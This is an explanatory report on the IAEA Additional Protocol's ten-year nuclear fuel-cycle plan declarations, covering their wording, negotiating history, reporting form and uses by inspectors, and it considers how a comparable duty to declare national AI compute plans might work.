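# Ten-year nuclear plans under the Additional Protocol and declared national plans for AI compute

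## What is being compared, and why?

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state can make with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether governments keep their promises to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. It supplements an older kind of agreement and requires the state to tell the IAEA much more about its nuclear industry. Most of what the state must report already exists, such as buildings, mines, factories and exports. One clause also requires it to report its approved general plans for the next ten years of its nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining through enrichment and reactors to waste.

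Many governments now also plan how much AI computing capacity they want, and several proposals for an international AI agreement include checks on that capacity. A clause modelled on the nuclear one would require each state to declare the capacity it expects to build. Its usefulness would depend partly on how the nuclear clause has worked and partly on how closely computer chips resemble uranium.

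### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The IAEA calls its checks "safeguards". Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state declares all its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they count and measure on site. They aim to notice in good time if a state diverts a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it could make one bomb. The IAEA sets that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

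For two decades inspectors focused on declared material at declared facilities and assessed each facility separately. They looked for undeclared production at the sites they visited, mainly at research reactors, but did not search the rest of the country. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a clandestine weapons programme while its comprehensive agreement was in force. That July the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, condemned Iraq for failing to declare material and activities. Inspectors could have verified all the material Iraq declared without learning of the programme.

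The Board concluded that the IAEA already had the legal authority to verify both the correctness of a declaration (what the state reports is accurate) and its completeness (the state has left nothing out). But inspectors lacked the information and access to do so. A reform effort called Programme 93+2 therefore divided the remedies into two groups. The IAEA could adopt some at once, above all the practice of evaluating a state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of plant by plant. Others needed new legal powers, so the Board approved a model text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, recounts this history and remarks that most of the information Britain now provides is of a kind not routinely sought or used for safeguards before.

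A one-page summary by the U.S. Department of Energy lists what a state must now declare, including fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of certain equipment, uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment, and the ten-year plans. The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit declared locations, and other places if a question or inconsistency arises, usually at 24 hours' notice. Little of this is nuclear material accounting in the old sense. Inspectors cannot locate uranium from a list of who makes centrifuge parts, but the list helps them judge whether the state's account of its nuclear activities is consistent.

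Rockwood (2018), in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, explains that when a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement adopts the Additional Protocol, it must accept every measure, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT choose which to accept. Britain, for example, accepted those that would help the IAEA detect hidden activities in states without nuclear weapons, or make inspections at designated British facilities more effective or efficient. This matters for the comparison with AI because the United States and China, without which an AI agreement would achieve little, are both among the five.

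Signing a protocol is also voluntary. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force at the end of 2024, or 73 per cent of the 188 states without nuclear weapons. Rockwood gives 127 for the end of 2017, so the number has grown slowly. Adding the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are narrower, brings the total to 143. Another 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force. Algeria is one of them. The IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, shows that the Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and that Algeria signed it in 2018, but gives no date of entry into force.

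### AI compute and its units

"AI compute" means the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. Operators mount accelerators in servers, often eight to a server, and link thousands of servers in a data centre that supplies electricity and cooling.

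People measure compute in chips, operations per second or megawatts of electrical power. Counting chips is the simplest method and fits customs records and purchase orders, but a new chip may do several times the work of its predecessor. Operations per second measure that work directly, so different chips can be added together. Megawatts are the easiest to estimate from outside, since a large data centre needs substations, cooling plant and a utility contract, but a power figure alone does not show which chips are in the building.

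Nvidia's H200 can be used to convert a number of chips into computing capacity and power. It is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but in November 2026 it was still the most advanced one that China could buy from Nvidia under an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia specifies about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and a maximum power of 700 watts. A cluster of 100,000 H200s therefore has a peak capacity of about 10^20 operations per second (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14), and the chips alone draw up to 70 megawatts.

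The servers draw more than that, because they also contain ordinary processors, memory and fans. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per accelerator, which puts the cluster at about 128 megawatts. The building also needs power for cooling and for losses in its electrical equipment. "Power usage effectiveness" is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computers draw. If it is 1.2, a plausible value for a modern site, the whole facility needs about 153 megawatts.

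So a bare figure in megawatts is ambiguous. Suppose a government announces one gigawatt of AI capacity, all for H200s. If the gigawatt is the total for the facilities, it can power about 650,000 chips. If it covers only the computers, it can power about 780,000. Dividing by the 700 watts on the chip's data sheet gives 1.4 million, more than twice the lowest figure. Operations per second are ambiguous too. Nvidia also advertises the H200 at nearly 4,000 trillion operations per second, four times the number used above, by counting operations on 8-bit numbers and assuming a shortcut that skips zeros. A declaration in either unit would have to state its conventions, or two honest states with identical data centres could report very different totals.

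Capacity is a rate, so it differs from the total compute a developer uses to train one model. Running at 40 per cent of its peak, a common efficiency in training, the cluster of 100,000 H200s would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

### Why proposals count compute, and where the likeness to uranium ends

A developer of advanced AI needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. The first three are hard for an outsider to count, and code and data can cross borders in seconds, leaving little trace. Accelerators, the chips that supply compute, are physical objects. Very few companies can design or manufacture the most advanced ones, so sales records exist, and the data centres that hold them in bulk are big enough to show up in satellite images and on electricity grids. The amount of compute also roughly limits how large a model a developer can train and how many copies of it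 can run at once. For these reasons, compute looks like AI's equivalent of fissile material, a scarce and visible input that inspectors could track. Proposals to track it continue to appear. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The two kinds of plan are similar but differ in several ways. Companies own most AI compute and decide what to build according to what they can sell. Private firms run reactors too, but no firm builds an enrichment plant without its government's full knowledge and approval. A data centre may need little more than a building permit and a grid connection, so a government that wanted to declare its national plans for compute might first have to ask companies what they intend to build.

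The same chips also serve many purposes. A cluster that trains a frontier model this month can forecast weather or recommend videos the next. Uranium has both peaceful and military uses too, but inspectors can measure its enrichment level, and a high level is suspicious in itself. An H200 has no comparable property that separates permitted uses from forbidden ones. Compute also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations, so any compute threshold would need to change over time.

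Chips also become outdated much faster than plutonium decays. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a stock made in the 1960s still matters today. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip in 2016, the P100, performed about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H200 performs about 47 times as many. A 2016 plan that gave its targets in numbers of chips would have been close to meaningless by 2026, even if the government had carried it out in full. American policy already treats the advantage of a given chip as temporary. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggested in November 2026 that Chinese buyers might get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips after two or three years, once better ones have overtaken them.

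Finally, a user can rent compute in another country. A state that wants plutonium for a bomb must at some point hold the plutonium, but a company in China can train a model on chips in a third country without importing anything. The Straits Times reported that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026, partly to prevent this. A declaration limited to a state's own territory would omit compute rented abroad.

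### Where international agreement on AI stands

At the end of November 2026, no treaty limits how much AI compute a state may have. The longest-running formal talks on AI are about lethal autonomous weapons, which have been discussed at the UN since 2013. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" on a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed negotiating actual rules, but failed. According to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, AI diplomacy in general is difficult partly because governments agree that AI carries risks but disagree about what makes it dangerous. This disagreement affects what a state should declare, because compute is the obvious thing to count if the worry is very large models, but a drone that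 picks its own targets needs hardly any.

The United States and China have begun their own talks on AI. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to convene by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The governments then set the next session for 27 November.

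The announced agenda for US-China cooperation on AI is modest. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also spoke in favour of minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had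 not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. He has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

None of these arrangements obliges a state to declare the compute it has or plans to build, and no other international instrument in force appears to do so either. The closest is probably the European Union's AI Act, which requires a company to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations. The cluster of 100,000 H200s would reach that threshold in about three days. But that duty falls on companies and covers single models, not what a country intends to build.

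A duty to declare compute plans would be new, and negotiators would have to decide whether it was worth the effort to obtain. Governments already publish AI strategies, many with capacity targets. If the obligation were loosely worded, a state could meet it by sending the verifier a copy of its strategy, which would add nothing to what was already public. If the state had to name sites, dates and amounts in agreed units, the verifier could compare the declaration with chip shipments, power contracts and satellite images. A similar obligation has existed under the Additional Protocol since December 1997, when the first protocol, Australia's, took effect. Experience with it can help show whether declared compute plans would inform a verifier or only repeat published strategy.

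## What must a state declare about its next ten years?

Article 2.a.(x) of the model Additional Protocol requires a state to declare its "general plans" for "the succeeding ten-year period" if they are "relevant to the development of the nuclear fuel cycle", including plans for research. A state must declare a plan only once its "appropriate authorities" have approved it. The clause is a single sentence that contains no numbers apart from the ten years and does not mention sites, capacities or dates. How much a state has to disclose therefore depends on how it interprets the clause's wording.

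The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives the fullest advice on interpreting these requirements. The IAEA issued a first version in August 1997, three months after its Board approved the model protocol, and later revised it in consultation with states. The guidelines, unlike the protocol, are not legally binding, but the IAEA reported that, with minor exceptions, every state that had submitted declarations before 2004 followed them.

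### How the wording changed during the negotiations

The request for plans came from the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, who included it in the first draft of the protocol. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) compares the successive drafts. Draft 1 covered planned research and planned further development of the national fuel cycle, including the planned locations of both if the state knew them. It set no time limit and did not distinguish between a ministry's plans and a company's.

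That line soon became the main difficulty. In December 1995 Germany told the Board that many separate bodies in industry and science, rather than a central authority, planned and financed nuclear activities. Most of these activities needed no licence or registration, so the government might not know about them. Germany was discussing the neighbouring clause on current research, but the problem was the same for plans. Draft 2 covered activities that the state owned, funded or authorised, plus any others that came to its knowledge. Draft 3 covered only those the state owned, funded or authorised. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the duty to report private-sector plans was dropped at this point and never restored.

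A committee of the Board, Committee 24, then negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997. Some members wanted to make the whole duty to report subject to national law. The Secretariat replied that this would let any state neutralise the protocol by passing a law. Germany suggested a narrower change, requiring automatic reporting only for activities that a government helped to plan or carry out. The United States and most other speakers opposed moving companies' research into a weaker article, but the committee's chairman moved it there in October 1996, and nobody objected the following January. A state now has to make only "every reasonable effort" to report such research, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste.

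After Draft 3, negotiators added the word "general", the ten-year limit and the condition of approval to the plan clause, and removed the request for planned locations. The history of the research clause suggests why. In that clause, "a description" became "a general description" in the same draft that moved companies' work to the weaker article. A condition of approval would also have met Germany's concern, because a government knows which plans it has approved but may have no legal power to find out what a company intends. This explanation is an inference from the order of the drafts.

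It is harder to say which governments wanted the clause. The article-by-article analysis *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* describes the United States as the strongest proponent of the model protocol, but supporting the whole package does not show that Washington cared much about ten-year plans. Rosenthal and colleagues report only one objection to the plan clause itself from the early drafts. In March 1996, Thailand asked that descriptions of planned research not violate states' sovereign rights. Thailand never explained the request, and nobody pursued it.

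### What each phrase covers

If a cabinet resolves to have 5,000 megawatts of nuclear power within ten years, the state should declare that target even if it has chosen neither a site nor a type of reactor. The cabinet is surely an appropriate authority, and the clause does not exempt plans that lack a location. The word "general" also limits how much detail the state must give. A government that already has a site, a supplier and a construction schedule can describe the project in a sentence or two, since the IAEA asks only for "a brief statement". The statement should be enough for the IAEA to understand how the project fits the state's declared programme and how that programme might develop, but it can leave out the cost, the builder and the source of the fuel.

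The ten-year period moves forward with each declaration. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a government has approved an enrichment plant and intends to start building it in 2038. The state may omit the plant because the period runs only to 2036. Two years later the period runs to 2038, and the state must add the plant even though the plan has not changed. The clause does not specify whether a state must declare a project that starts within the period and finishes afterwards. The natural reading is that it must, because construction is itself a development of the fuel cycle.

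The term "fuel cycle" is broad here. On the IAEA's form, a state can enter a stage such as conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors or reprocessing, or "any other part of the fuel cycle", such as uranium mining. The word "development" is less clear. If a government approves a plan to close all its reactors within eight years, the state could argue either way under the model text alone about whether that counts as development. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation avoids the problem by defining a relevant plan as one that affects any characteristic of the civil fuel cycle, changes the country's nuclear production capacity or adds to its knowledge of the fuel cycle. A closure would count under that definition.

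Planned research means work on a process or system in the fuel cycle. The protocol's definition excludes basic science and research on medical, agricultural and industrial uses of radioisotopes. If a project has no connection with the state's current programme or its planned facilities, the IAEA asks for an explanation. Without one, it would be hard to understand why a country with no plans to reprocess was researching reprocessing. A harder case is a company that plans to start its own enrichment research in three years, without public money. The article on companies' research covers only work already under way, and the plan clause covers only approved plans, so the state need not report the research until it starts unless a planning authority has approved it.

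The IAEA reads "appropriate authorities" as the government bodies responsible for long-range planning of the fuel cycle. A state must therefore declare a reactor still under study if the planning body has approved the general plan behind the study, even if nobody has made the final decision to build it. If the body has only commissioned a feasibility study and approved no plan, the state may omit the reactor.

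The same distinction decides whether a state must declare a company's unlicensed project. The regulator that licenses reactors usually does not plan the country's energy supply, so a state must declare a project that its energy ministry has approved, even if the project has no licence. But if a company has bought land and ordered a design without any planning body's approval, the state may leave the project out. The IAEA asks for approved plans from both government and the private sector. This seems to conflict with Rosenthal and colleagues' finding that private plans were dropped in Draft 3, but the two are compatible if the clause covers private plans only once they are approved. A state that declared only its own projects would be ignoring the guidelines, but it could defend itself by citing the negotiating history.

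The clause does not define approval either, so it could mean a law, a cabinet decision or a minister's signature on a strategy. This is probably the widest gap in the text, because a government can work on a plan for years without having to declare it, as long as it delays the formal decision.

### The form, the deadlines and "No change"

The IAEA gives two purposes for the information. One is to help the agency plan for the long term, since inspecting a new plant takes staff and equipment. The other is to give more assurance that the state's present nuclear programme and research are broadly consistent with its declared plans.

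The official form is a table with a short header. Each row has an entry number, a reference to any related entry in another declaration, the fuel cycle stage, and spaces for development plans, research plans and comments. For development plans, the IAEA asks for the intended results, any target completion dates or overall schedule, and the locations involved. For research plans, it asks for a general description, the objectives, the schedule and the locations. Negotiators had removed the request for locations from the binding text, but the guidelines restored it as advice.

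All of this goes into the two plan columns as free text. The form has no separate column for capacity, date or place, so a state can complete every column without providing anything an inspector could measure. The IAEA's form for exports of nuclear equipment is much stricter, with columns for the item's identity, quantity, place of intended use and export date. Similarly, states that declare the further processing of nuclear waste must give an address precise enough for inspectors to announce a visit without ambiguity, while "the locations involved" in a ten-year plan can be a region.

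The first declaration is due within 180 days after the protocol enters into force. For a protocol that entered into force on 1 March 2027, the deadline would be 28 August. The state may choose any date in between as the "as of" date, when the information was correct. It must then send an update by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. If a government already sending annual updates approves a new reactor programme on 2 January 2027, it does not have to tell the IAEA until 15 May 2028, more than sixteen months later. The IAEA invites states to send additions sooner, but the protocol does not oblige them to.

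Updates contain only what is new or different. If a state has nothing to add, it may send only the header with the words "No change". If it has no plans at all, it enters "Nothing to Declare". The "No change" option comes from the protocol, which requires a state to indicate when its earlier information still holds. If an update does not mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes that the entry remains valid. So a government that abandons a project has to report this, or the project stays on its record.

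Because the ten-year period moves forward, each update covers one more year at the far end, even if the state enters only "No change". On a strict reading, a state that enters "No change" every year from 2027 to 2031 declares each time that its authorities have approved nothing new, including for the year just added. If the government had approved a reprocessing plant in 2029, that year's entry would be false, though it might still be true if the state's original declaration was vague enough to cover such a plant.

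Once a state decides to build a facility, or authorises its construction, it must send the IAEA early design information and then removes the project from its ten-year declarations. The clause therefore mainly covers the period between the approval of a general plan and the decision to build.

The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), number 21 in its Services Series, gives broader advice but changes nothing of substance in the plan declaration. It keeps the 180-day and 15 May deadlines and the "no change" entry, and it has no legal force either. It adds an example of an appropriate authority, the agency responsible for energy production, such as a ministry of energy or natural resources. It also describes a good declaration as one detailed enough for the IAEA to judge whether it is coherent and consistent with other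 information.

The 2016 wording differs in emphasis. It refers to a state's "approved ten-year plan" and to "official State plans", and its short section on the subject does not mention the private sector. But a country without a single official planning document may still have plans to report, because the treaty text covers "general plans" in the plural and does not require them to be in one document. The 2004 guidelines, which explicitly mention approved private plans, remain the better guide.

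### Ruritania's reactors

The IAEA filled in the form for an imaginary country, Ruritania, to show what it expects. The first declaration, as of 1 October 2001, has four entries. Ruritania plans to explore for uranium, open a mine and look for thorium in cooperation with another country. It plans laboratory tests of a laser method of enriching uranium between 2003 and 2006, depending on the results of current work. It plans a power station with three light-water reactors (the most common type, cooled by ordinary water) somewhere in the west of the country. It also plans a second reactor at an existing site, with construction to begin by the end of 2002.

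The entries differ in precision. Ruritania names the town where the enrichment tests will take place and the agency that will carry them out. The power station would be many times larger, but Ruritania gives only its region because it is still studying possible sites and reactor designs. No date in the declaration is later than 2007, so even the IAEA's own example covers little more than half of the ten-year period.

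The first update gives the position as of 31 December 2001. Its only entry refers back to the entry on the western power station.

| | As of 1 October 2001 | As of 31 December 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reactors | Three | Two |
| Type | Light-water | Advanced boiling-water, a kind of light-water reactor |
| Capacity of each | About 1,200 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Total capacity | About 3,600 MW | 2,600 MW |
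| Site | Western Ruritania | Calorica, western Ruritania |
| Next date | Final decision by early 2002 | Construction of the first reactor to begin by February 2005, the second a year later |

Planned capacity has fallen by about 28 per cent, so Ruritania will need less fuel than under the first plan. If it still built a fuel plant large enough for three reactors, the IAEA would have reason to ask why. The agency also knows where to watch for construction and by what date it should be visible. The two declarations together show that Ruritania chose the site and the design within a particular three-month period, and that it kept to its own timetable for deciding. Neither declaration alone would show any of this.

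In the update, Ruritania does not explain why it reduced the project or whether it has cancelled or postponed the third reactor. It also does not say when the station will start operating or which company will run it. The update leaves out the mines, the laser tests and the second reactor at the existing site, so under the IAEA's rule those plans still stand.

The example is informative because Ruritania's first entry was specific. If that entry had said only "new reactors are planned in the west", the government could have cut the plan from three reactors to two and picked Calorica, and the entry would still have been true. The government might then have felt entitled to send "No change". A fuller answer would fit the guidelines better, since they call for schedules and locations, but under the protocol the IAEA would have little ground for calling the short entry a violation.

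The Office for Nuclear Regulation reused the example in its January 2025 guidance. It placed the reactors in "Western England" and made the dates about twenty years later, but kept the numbers, the site name and the level of detail, so British nuclear operators who consult the guidance see the standard the IAEA set in 2004.

### British, European and other versions

Britain's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2018) adds the word "civil" to the clause, so that it covers the development of the "civil" nuclear fuel cycle. The word would make little difference for a country without nuclear weapons, which has promised that all its nuclear material is for peaceful use. But Britain has warheads and nuclear-powered submarines, and it can leave out plans for the material and facilities that serve them. Most of Britain's other declarations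 cover only activities with some link to a state without nuclear weapons, but its ten-year plans must include purely domestic projects.

The regulator collects the information from nuclear operators by the end of February, combines it and sends a national declaration to the IAEA by 15 May. Its guidance is inconsistent about what operators must report. The explanatory text, like the treaty, covers plans that the appropriate authorities have approved. But under a flowchart in the guidance, operators must declare planned activities that "have been approved or are waiting for approval". The wider wording may help the regulator to learn early about plans that are likely to win approval. Britain's duty to the IAEA still covers only approved plans, but the flowchart shows that a government can collect information about pending projects, at least in an industry as heavily regulated as nuclear power.

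The EU's version is the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999). Its original parties, besides the IAEA, are thirteen EU states without nuclear weapons and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The protocol divides the reporting between Euratom and the states. Euratom declares uranium mines and certain stocks of uranium and thorium, and both describe the buildings on nuclear sites. Each state alone declares its ten-year plans, and only approval by the authorities "in the State" counts. No common European plan goes to the IAEA under this clause. This division makes sense because Euratom runs a common system of nuclear material accounting for its members, while national governments decide whether to build reactors.

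The differences are larger among the nuclear-weapon states. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in the first volume of the same *Review*, report that the United States accepted every measure in the model protocol, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with states without nuclear weapons. The American acceptance came with a national security exclusion, which lets the United States withhold information and access. The Chinese and Russian position seems to mean that neither country has to declare a purely domestic reactor programme.

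## What can inspectors do with a ten-year plan?

At its most basic, a ten-year plan helps the IAEA work out how many inspectors it will need. Comprehensive safeguards agreements limit the time inspectors can spend on routine visits to each facility, and the limit depends on what the facility does. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaty texts, reprints the formulas. For a reactor the limit is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel it is 30 × √E days, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, so a plant that separates a tonne a year could need about 950 days, the same as nineteen reactors. The IAEA can therefore plan its budget from an entry that gives only the fuel cycle stage and a rough date.

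The IAEA also expects the plans to make a state's nuclear programme more transparent. In practice, the agency then has fewer questions to ask. If a state has already declared that it will build reactors, inspectors will not be surprised when it imports control rods.

For detecting a hidden programme, the most important use is comparing the plan with what the state is doing now.

### Checking a plan against research, imports and workshops

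Suppose a country has declared plans for two power reactors by 2035 and intends to buy their fuel abroad. Its ten-year plan does not mention enrichment, which raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. The same technology can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed inside tubes called rotors.

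Three other declarations do not fit this plan. First, the country reports that a state institute is developing components from materials that resist uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA's 2004 guidelines give such work as an example of research with a nuclear purpose. Second, another country reports that it has exported rotor tubes to a company in the first country and gives the company's name and address. The IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm the delivery, and it has 60 days to reply. Third, the first country declares a workshop that makes 2,000 rotor tubes a year, although the country exports only 500.

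The IAEA compares the output of such workshops with the country's own needs and its exports. This country has no enrichment plant and, according to its plan, will not build one, so it needs no rotor tubes. The workshop's 1,500 tubes a year and the imported tubes therefore have no declared use. Without the ten-year plan, an analyst would still notice the surplus, but the government could say it was stocking up for a future plant. Since it has declared no such plant, it needs another explanation.

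Under Article 2.c of the protocol, the IAEA may ask the state to amplify or clarify anything in its declarations. The IAEA's 2016 guidance suggests a reply within 30 days and asks the state to submit a corrected version of the line in question. The government might reply in several ways:

- The tubes are waiting for a foreign customer. Inspectors can examine the workshop's shipping records and later check whether the export appears in the state's quarterly declaration.
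- The institute is working for another country's enrichment programme. The IAEA can compare this account with the other country's declarations.
- The energy ministry is considering enrichment but has not approved a plan. This would be consistent with the ten-year plan clause, and inspectors would find it hard to disprove.
- The government forgot to declare an approved enrichment project. It can correct the declaration, and the IAEA can then start asking about the project itself.

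If the reply does not settle the matter, the IAEA can request a visit. Article 4.d requires the agency to give the state a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, the agency cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. Inspectors may then go to the institute, the workshop and the address that received the imported tubes. They can look around, use radiation detectors, examine production and shipping records and take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces to collect microscopic particles. Particles of enriched uranium in a workshop that supposedly never handled uranium would be strong evidence of undeclared work.

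The right to make these visits comes from the declarations on research, manufacturing and imports. The ten-year plan only helps to show that something needs explaining, and it must be reasonably specific to do this well. If the government had declared that it was "considering options for future fuel supply, including enrichment", the research, the imports and the workshop would all have fitted its plan. The IAEA would still have wanted to know where the tubes went, but it could not have pointed to a contradiction. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme might therefore prefer a vague plan for enrichment to no plan at all, though even a vague plan would draw attention to enrichment.

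### Where the plan enters the evaluation of a state

The IAEA considers such a mismatch when it evaluates the state as a whole. Its analysts compare the declarations with all the other information they have and, according to the 2016 guidance, assess the state's activities "in the context of its longer term plans".

Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, describe how such information affects inspections. One of the six factors the IAEA considers is the technical capability of the state's nuclear industry. Analysts assess this using the state's own reports, its Additional Protocol declarations, other countries' trade reports and open sources that the IAEA has validated. They then work out how the state could acquire material for a bomb, and estimate how long each route and each step in it would take. If the state could build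 a centrifuge plant, for example, the IAEA might give higher priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride.

This priority depends on what the state is able to do, so the IAEA could watch for uranium hexafluoride in the imaginary country whatever its ten-year plan contained. The plan could still affect the time estimate. If the government had declared a conversion plant, which turns uranium concentrate into hexafluoride, analysts could expect one of the missing steps to become easier within a few years. No one can say how much weight the plan carries in general. Cooley and Moran considered numerical measures for the six factors but concluded that the broad characteristics of a state "cannot be meaningfully quantified".

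When a state answers questions badly, the IAEA may carry out more inspections, and if the state is unwilling to cooperate, the Director General may inform the Board. Cooley and Moran also report that deficiencies in important areas of cooperation have kept several states with a protocol in force from receiving the "broader conclusion", the IAEA's finding that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. An evasive answer about a ten-year plan could count towards such a deficiency, although Cooley and Moran do not mention a case in which it did.

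The evaluation gives inspectors no new legal powers. The IAEA (2014) assured governments that this approach would create no additional rights or obligations for either side. A suspicious plan can therefore influence which places inspectors visit, but only among those the agreements already allow them to enter.

### Can inspectors visit a place named only in a plan?

Article 5 of the model protocol lists the places open to complementary access, mostly by citing the declarations that mention them. Inspectors may go anywhere on a nuclear site, and may visit uranium mines and declared stocks of certain nuclear materials and waste. They may also visit closed facilities to confirm that the state has decommissioned them. To resolve a question or an inconsistency, they may visit places that the state named in its declarations on research and manufacturing, or when confirming an import. The list does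 not include Article 2.a.(x), the ten-year plan clause, so if a government writes that it will build a reactor in a particular valley, that entry gives inspectors no right to go there.

Inspectors can visit some planned locations regardless of the plan. They could already visit any part of the existing site where Ruritania planned its second reactor, but they had no such right for its western power station.

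Article 5.c also lets the IAEA take environmental samples at any other location it chooses if it needs to resolve a question about the correctness and completeness of information provided under Article 2. The ten-year plan is part of that information, so a doubt about the plan could justify a visit to a place that no declaration mentions. If the samples did not settle the question, inspectors could also look around and use radiation detectors. The state may say that it cannot provide access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means. Sampling is also poorly suited to a plant under construction, because the plant has not yet handled any nuclear material that could leave traces.

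The protocol also forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it could not visit every planned location once a year. Comprehensive safeguards agreements allow "special inspections" when the information from a state is inadequate, and these can extend to additional locations. The IAEA must first consult the state and normally needs its agreement. If the two sides disagree and the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act. The IAEA says in its 2016 guidance that it has not often carried out special inspections.

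Even with unlimited access, inspectors can see only what exists on the day they visit. If they enter a supposed pump factory and find working centrifuges, they have shown that the state's account of its present activities was false. But if they find only pumps, and the cabinet decides six months later to enrich uranium there, they have not missed anything, because the state's declaration was true when the state made it.

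A government can also lie about its plans by leaving out a project it has already approved. That would breach the protocol, but the evidence would be in cabinet minutes or a budget, which inspectors have no general right to examine under the protocol. The records they can examine concern nuclear material, production and shipping, so the IAEA would have to rely on published documents, tenders for equipment or information from other governments.

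A state also does not break the protocol by failing to carry out its plan. The clause only requires it to declare what its authorities have approved. If a government declares four reactors and builds none, the IAEA may ask why, but it has no violation to report.

### Early design information

For a specific plant, the IAEA relies on a separate requirement that every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement send it design information about new facilities. The original model text required this "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" and left the exact deadline to the subsidiary arrangements, detailed documents that the IAEA agrees with each state. Under the old version of Code 3.1, the relevant part of those arrangements, the deadline was normally 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A state could spend years building an enrichment plant in secret without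 breaking its agreement, as long as it notified the IAEA roughly six months before the plant received uranium.

The discovery of Iraq's programme made this rule look much too lenient. The IAEA (2013) lists early provision of design information among the measures the Board approved between 1991 and 1993. The Board made this decision in February 1992, and the IAEA then rewrote the code. Under the new version, modified Code 3.1, a state must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises its construction, whichever comes first.

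The table applies the rules to an imaginary reactor in a country that also has an Additional Protocol in force.

| Date | Event or deadline | What the IAEA receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The energy ministry approves a general plan for the reactor | Nothing yet |
| 15 May 2028 | Annual protocol update for 2027 | An entry in the ten-year plan |
| 1 June 2029 | The government decides to build | Preliminary design information |
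| 2 September 2030 | 180 days before construction | A completed design questionnaire, based on construction plans |
| 1 March 2031 | Construction begins | Further details as the design develops |
| 5 March 2036 | 180 days before the first fuel arrives | A new questionnaire, based on the reactor as built |
| 1 September 2036 | The first fuel arrives | Regular reports on nuclear material |

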